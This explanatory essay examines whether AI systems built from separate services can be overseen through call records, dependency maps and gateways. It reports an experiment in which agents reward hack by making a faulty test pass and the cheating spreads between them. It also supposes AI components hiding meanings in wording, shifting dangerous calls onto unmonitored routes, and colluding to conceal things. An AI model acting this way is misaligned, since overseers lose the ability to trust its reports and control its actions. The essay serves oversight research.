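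Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, for which researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail, so the cause of each failure is known. But these records average only 7.5 steps, according to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, and inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

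*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) also inserted errors, to test which parts of a record an investigator needs. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong item, such as another customer's order. Later components followed the reference correctly and changed the wrong item, and a final check found the mismatch. With the full record, five language models each found the original error in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still detected almost every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Nearly all their answers named the later change to the wrong item as the origin.

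That result is partly due to the test's design, because Zhu and Pu chose a narrow set of fields that left out the faulty choice itself. But the same pattern appeared in 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, where the models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with the text of the agents' messages and in none without it. A company that also records this text should do better.

The models also blamed components without sufficient evidence. Zhu and Pu gave them pairs of runs that had identical visible records but errors from different components, and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of these cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one in every case.

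### How cheating spreads along known links

Even an overseer with a complete and correct edge list may not know how agents influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

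Vaid placed agents in networks of 256 and showed each one the latest code from six neighbours, and therefore knew all 1,536 links. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

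A smaller experiment shows more directly why the content matters. When agents read a shared file that contained a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, 96% of them cheated. The share fell to 68% when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An edge list would be the same in both cases. A list of only the calls between agents would omit this link, because the agents influenced one another through a file, much as services do through a shared database.

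These results may not hold for every group of agents. The tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 submissions for a second problem involved cheating. Behavior also varied by model. The network experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An overseer would therefore need to know which model each agent runs on and what it reads, as well as which agents are connected.

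## The claim that AI built from separate services stays legible

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for building advanced AI from separate services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that developers do not need a single superintelligent agent, because many AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do everything such an agent could. One of the services would develop new ones to meet new demands. Most of the report covers what such systems could do and their risks, but a short section covers how well people could understand them.

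### What Drexler's report says

Drexler claims that people can understand and control a system of AI services at a higher level without understanding the inside of each service. Neural networks process information as long lists of numbers that people usually cannot interpret, and Drexler thinks it unwise to assume that this will change. But developers can decide what information each component receives and what they train it to do. They can also monitor what passes between components "if we choose", so monitoring is a separate decision and does not follow from dividing up the work.

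The report suggests several ways to use the boundaries between components:

- Withhold information. A component cannot pass on something it never knew, whatever code it uses for its messages.
- Provide an ability from outside. If a component can cheaply call a vision service during training, it has little reason to develop vision of its own. Its use of vision then appears as a call.
- Test the messages. Developers can train another network to extract, say, an image from a coded message. If it succeeds, the message contains information about the image. Drexler restricts this to messages whose form does not actively resist such tests.
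- Watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production will normally call services for cooking and delivery. If it calls services for making nerve poisons and delivering them in food, that might trigger a warning. Drexler calls this a kind of "mind reading", because the observer need not understand how each service works.

Watching for unusual calls and withholding information from a service both require a record of calls. Suppose developers never give customers' addresses to a planning service, but a billing service has them and both services use the same file store. The developers can be sure that the planning service lacks the addresses only if they know about the shared store.

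Drexler does not say these measures are enough. He warns that services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build, and that having the means of control prevents "neither accidents nor abuse".

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger claim when he summarised the report in January 2019. He wrote that the services communicate through clearly defined channels, so the system as a whole is transparent even though each service may be opaque. Drexler's wording supports only the claim that developers could make the system transparent.

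### Later versions of the idea

After large language models appeared, Drexler proposed what he calls an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan with the models' advice, and separate agents carry it out in small steps. He describes the plans as "externalized and interpretable" because they exist outside the model that wrote them. He adds in a footnote that the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, but people may be able to do so only "with caveats". He also explains that an open agency is a set of roles, and that one large model could fill all of them.

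In *Role Architectures*, Drexler gives "legible solutions" as one reason to divide work into roles, but he treats "interpretability by design" as a research goal for the systems' memory. He wants people to be able to audit what a system has stored, where it came from and how the system used it, and warns that this may be hard to achieve without losing capability.

One reader worried that models would learn to hide meanings in ordinary language. Drexler replied that other models could probably explain such messages, but that relying on this "seems unwise". He would accept unreadable messages between the models that draft and test a plan, as long as the plan itself is clear.

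Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought make a related proposal in their essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They want developers to divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step, instead of training the whole system on its final results. *The spectrum* (2022), a part of that essay, gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. A person could check any of the steps the system would take: clarifying the question, searching for studies, checking each study's quality and relevance, and combining those that pass.

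Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", but it requires people to understand each component's role and have good reasons to expect the component to fulfil it. They say Drexler's services partly meet this requirement, because each has a clear role but developers train it based on its results.

A diagram of components can also reveal little. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has three networks. One represents the position, one predicts how a move will change it, and one evaluates positions and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to win, so the predicting network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of the game, even though MuZero seems to contain a model of the game that a person could inspect. An overseer could know all three networks and every connection between them without knowing what information they exchange.

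None of these works claims that a system becomes legible just because developers divide it into services.

### The argument in four steps

The hope that such systems will be easier to oversee rests on an argument like this:

1. Developers divide the work among services with bounded tasks.
2. Overseers can inspect the messages between the services.
3. Overseers can therefore know the structure of the whole system.
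4. Knowing the structure lets them notice dangerous behaviour.

Drexler asserts versions of steps 1, 2 and 4. He leaves step 3 mostly implicit, but the food example depends on it, because a call to a poison service cannot trigger a warning if nobody has a record of the call.

Microservices are a good test of the move from step 2 to step 3. Each service has a limited job, and an engineer with the right access can usually examine the traffic between any two of them. Companies still needed special tools to list their dependencies, because an engineer who can examine any connection must first find out which ones exist.

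To reconstruct a system's structure from its messages, an operator needs a recording point on every route, correct names for the services at both ends, and records that include rare calls. Any of these can fail separately. Messages sent through queues could bypass the recording points, Netflix's old flow logs got some service names wrong, and Google's sampling missed some rare calls. Following one task through the system also requires an identifier that survives every step, and many of TikTok's identifiers did not.

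The argument therefore also needs the premise that every message passes through a point that records or authorises it and identifies the sender and receiver. With that premise, step 3 follows, at least for messages sent while the recording was on. Meta came close to satisfying the premise with a shared calling library, and Monzo with network rules. Both had to impose these on services that were already separate.

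This evidence has much less bearing on whether AI developers will keep their services separate, or on whether an overseer with a complete map would recognise danger.

### From a known structure to a warning

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that combining many narrow services to do new tasks is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world. Developers might train a coordinating service to do it. If that service had goals of its own, it could use all the others to pursue them, and a complete map of the services would not solve this problem.

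Suppose a coordinator can call 100 services and a typical job takes five calls. There are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible sequences of calls, all drawn from the same 100 edges. If the coordinator has legitimate uses for a chemistry service, a delivery service and a catering service, the edge list looks the same whether it is planning a banquet or a poisoning. An overseer would need to see the calls for each job, in order, and preferably their contents.

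Shah replied to Ngo that monitoring which services a system calls for which task would still help, though a goal-directed coordinator would remain dangerous. This is reasonable, but a dependency graph isn't enough to match calls to tasks. That requires unbroken traces from the original request to the last call.

Warnings also have to be rare enough for people to investigate. A service that checks food for contamination may legitimately need to send queries about poisons. Suppose one job in a million is dangerous, and a rule flags every dangerous job along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. The overseer gets about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous job. Reading the contents of the calls could reduce the number of false alarms, but only if people or other models can interpret those contents.

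### Whether the services would stay separate

Ngo and Shah both doubt that systems with clear divisions would remain competitive. Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but objects to requiring that people understand what each module does and how it communicates with the others. Ngo expects this to be "very uncompetitive" with letting the system learn its own arrangement. Ngo gives the example of writing the commentary, which meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revising it along the way. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would transfer that impression to a service for writing essays.

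Shah expected developers to build structured systems first, then gradually replace them with integrated ones as computing power and data grew. Shah argued that the more closely developers integrate the services, the harder it becomes to say what information any one of them lacks. That would undermine Drexler's method of withholding information.

Services can become more closely integrated without changing the edge list. In the shop from the previous section, a coordinator passes a complaint to a records agent and a refunds agent. Suppose the shop trains all three together to keep refund costs low. The records agent might learn to write "the parcel has arrived" when a customer seems likely to give up, and "the parcel arrived" otherwise, and the refunds agent might learn to refuse refunds to the first group. The same agents would still call each other, and every message would be in plain English,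 but a reader would miss what the wording conveyed. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe more generally how training a whole system for one measure changes what its components do, until nobody can interpret them separately.

They hope a system could resist this. One component might propose a change that improves results but blurs the roles, and another might reject it for that reason. They admit this protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly clear line between components with their own role and those without one.

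Drexler answers that a broad system serves many unrelated purposes, so there is no single measure for training all of it. A system that drives cars and makes conversation would do better to use separate resources for each. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler adds that simple, general designs have won out in how developers build models, but people may still divide up the work when they use those models.

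Events have partly supported both sides. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report four years later, Drexler concedes that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. But people also combine these models into larger workflows. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent summary of his ideas, describes systems with many components as dominant.

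This outcome weakens one part of the original case. In 2019, Drexler could argue that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, so a component's task revealed the limits of its abilities. But a general model used as a translator may also be able to plan routes well. Its role then shows only what its operators want it to do, so an overseer has to rely more on controlling its inputs and connections.

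### Making recording or permission compulsory

An operator could supply the missing premise by force. The shop could give its agents no network access except through a gateway, which would work as follows:

1. When a complaint arrives, the gateway gives it an identifier and a short list of permitted calls.
2. The records agent asks the gateway to contact the order lookup, and includes the identifier.
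3. The gateway checks the list and stores the identifier, both names and the message.
4. It forwards the message. If the identifier is missing or the call is not on the list, it refuses.

A lost identifier would make the call fail, unlike at TikTok, so somebody would probably fix it. A separate list for each task would also be much more restrictive than one permanent list, because an agent that handles refunds on one job and supplier contracts on the next would not need access to both at once.

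Monzo's experience suggests that a company can enforce rules like these across a large system. With AI agents, however, a person or another model would have to predict which calls each task needs. If the lists of permitted calls were too short, agents would keep failing, and the operator would be tempted to allow everything. The gateway would then still record calls but no longer restrict them.

The operator must also decide what happens when the gateway breaks. Stopping all work is safe but disruptive. Google's software instead kept running without checks if its list was corrupted. Every file store and database also has to be behind the gateway, or agents can exchange data there without it being recorded. The log also doesn't cover what happens inside another company's system.

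Within those limits, compulsory recording is a good way to keep the system legible. Legibility then depends on the gateway and on the rule that nothing may bypass it. A single program with many tools would also benefit from that rule.

### The cost of a missing edge

Perhaps companies have incomplete maps because complete ones are not worth the money. Suppose a company's map lacks 2,000 edges, and each has a 1% chance per year of prolonging an outage at a cost of £20,000. The expected loss is

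2,000 × 0.01 × £20,000 = £400,000 a year.

If finding the missing edges would cost £1 million a year, the company should leave them out of its dependency graph. But if just one of them had a 1% chance per year of contributing to a £1 billion disaster, finding that edge alone would justify spending up to £10 million a year. An overseer of powerful AI might therefore pay for a complete dependency graph even though an online shop would not.

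The companies' behaviour partly fits this explanation. Google accepted low sampling rates because it mainly wanted to find slow searches, while Monzo did the work of listing every permitted call because it was worried about intruders. But indifference does not explain everything, because Netflix wanted a reliable map and still struggled to build one, and dependency problems caused severe outages at Meta.

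The reply also assumes that missing edges are no more likely to be dangerous than the others. Suppose a map contains 990 of a system's 1,000 edges, and one edge is dangerous. If the ten missing edges are random, the dangerous one has a 1% chance of being among them. Now suppose that developers penalise an AI system in training whenever a monitor flags one of its calls. Dangerous calls on monitored routes would become rarer, and the remaining ones would tend to be on routes without a monitor. The map would still have 99% recall, but it could be very likely to lack the dangerous edge. Ordinary services do not adapt to monitoring in this way, so recall figures from companies could be too optimistic for AI.

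### Letting AI recover the structure

AI systems can already do some of this work. Backstitch, which uses a coding agent, repaired hundreds of lost links at TikTok, and NEO followed data between services written in several languages. Better models should make both kinds of tool cheaper and more thorough.

AI systems cannot recover what the records do not contain. A more intelligent system reading the shared load balancer's flow log would still have seven candidate graphs. It could, however, change the services so that future logs distinguished between those graphs, which is roughly what Backstitch does. AI is therefore more promising as a way to improve recording than as a substitute for it.

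Using several AI systems to map the dependencies helps only with errors they do not share. If three systems each independently miss a random 10% of the edges, together they miss about 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three rely on the same log, which lacks 5% of the edges, they will all miss that 5%.

The mapping systems might also have the same faults as the services they examine, or even collude with them to conceal something. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile when there are many different systems and one that does not take part is enough to expose the rest. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds adversarial roles and limits on communication to the conditions that prevent it.

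Limiting communication between systems brings back the original problem, because an operator has to know every channel between them to be sure that they cannot collude. The operator can avoid this by starting with only a few systems. Three mapping systems that each read a log and report to a person need only six connections, which a person could check without AI. The operator could then use the three systems to examine thousands of services, provided that nothing else connected them, including shared files.

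### A single model has no such edges to inspect

Drexler always compares AI built from separate services with a single opaque agent. Four years after the report, he wrote that putting many different tasks into one black box would "recreate necessary task structures while making them opaque". On this view, even an incomplete dependency graph is better than none.

The refund example supports him. With three agents, the misread date appears in the records agent's message to the coordinator, where an investigator can find it. If one agent did the whole job, it would make only two calls, to the lookup and the payment system. The misreading would happen inside the model, and an investigator might see only that the agent had read a date and then paid £80.

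But the two remaining calls are the ones that interact with the outside world. An overseer who wants to prevent improper payments can put a check in front of the payment system in either design. Splitting the work into separate services mainly helps explain why a payment happened.

Splitting an AI into services also creates more connections to track, and a partial map of them can mislead people in a way that a black box doesn't, because they may assume the map is complete. Netflix's view that incomplete dependency information is worse than none was about outages. It is probably too strong for oversight, where a person can use a partial map as a list of things to check. Even so, a map should come with an estimate of what it lacks.

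Besides examining edges, researchers try to understand models by interpreting what happens inside neural networks. Stuhlmüller and Byun see this as a complement to dividing up the work, because the better people are at dividing it, the less they need to know about the inside of each part. A system of a few medium-sized components could use both methods.

### Where AI services differ from ordinary ones

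Reading code, as Monzo did, would transfer less well to AI than recording calls as they happen, because agents choose many of their calls while they work. Recording should transfer well, since it depends much less on whether a programmer or an agent chose the calls.

The set of agents could also change far faster than a set of services. If a coordinator starts three helpers, each helper starts three more, and each of those starts another three, one request creates 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 new agents. At 1,000 requests a day, that is 39,000 new agents a day, compared with about 270 new service names a day at Meta. A list of names would be out of date within minutes. An overseer would instead need a record of which agent started which, and a stable label for each type of agent.

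Free text can make a request easier to understand, but it is harder to check. An agent asking for a refund will often give its reasons, which an order number alone doesn't provide. But software can easily check that a field contains an order number, and can't easily check that a paragraph contains no hidden instruction. Drexler observed that tasks which require separate AI components to communicate tend to expose information, and wondered how to train the components not to conceal messages in it.

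Some features of AI models would make an investigator's work easier. A model in use does not normally change unless its developers retrain it, so an investigator who has kept the inputs can run the same version on them again. Many models also start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so they cannot pass information from one task to the next unless they have written it down somewhere. Persistent memory removes this protection, which is why Drexler wants people to be able to audit its contents.

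The greatest advantage AI developers have is that they can still require identifiers, logs and permissions before they connect their first two agents. Uber, Netflix and TikTok had to add or repair recording in systems that already had many services and users. Many agents already reach tools through common standards, which are a convenient place to set these requirements.

Even then, the log would miss some connections. In a footnote to *Role Architectures*, Drexler imagines AI systems that read the internet and give their outputs to people, some of whom post them on web pages that the same systems can read. One system's output would then become another's input without any gateway inside the company recording the connection.
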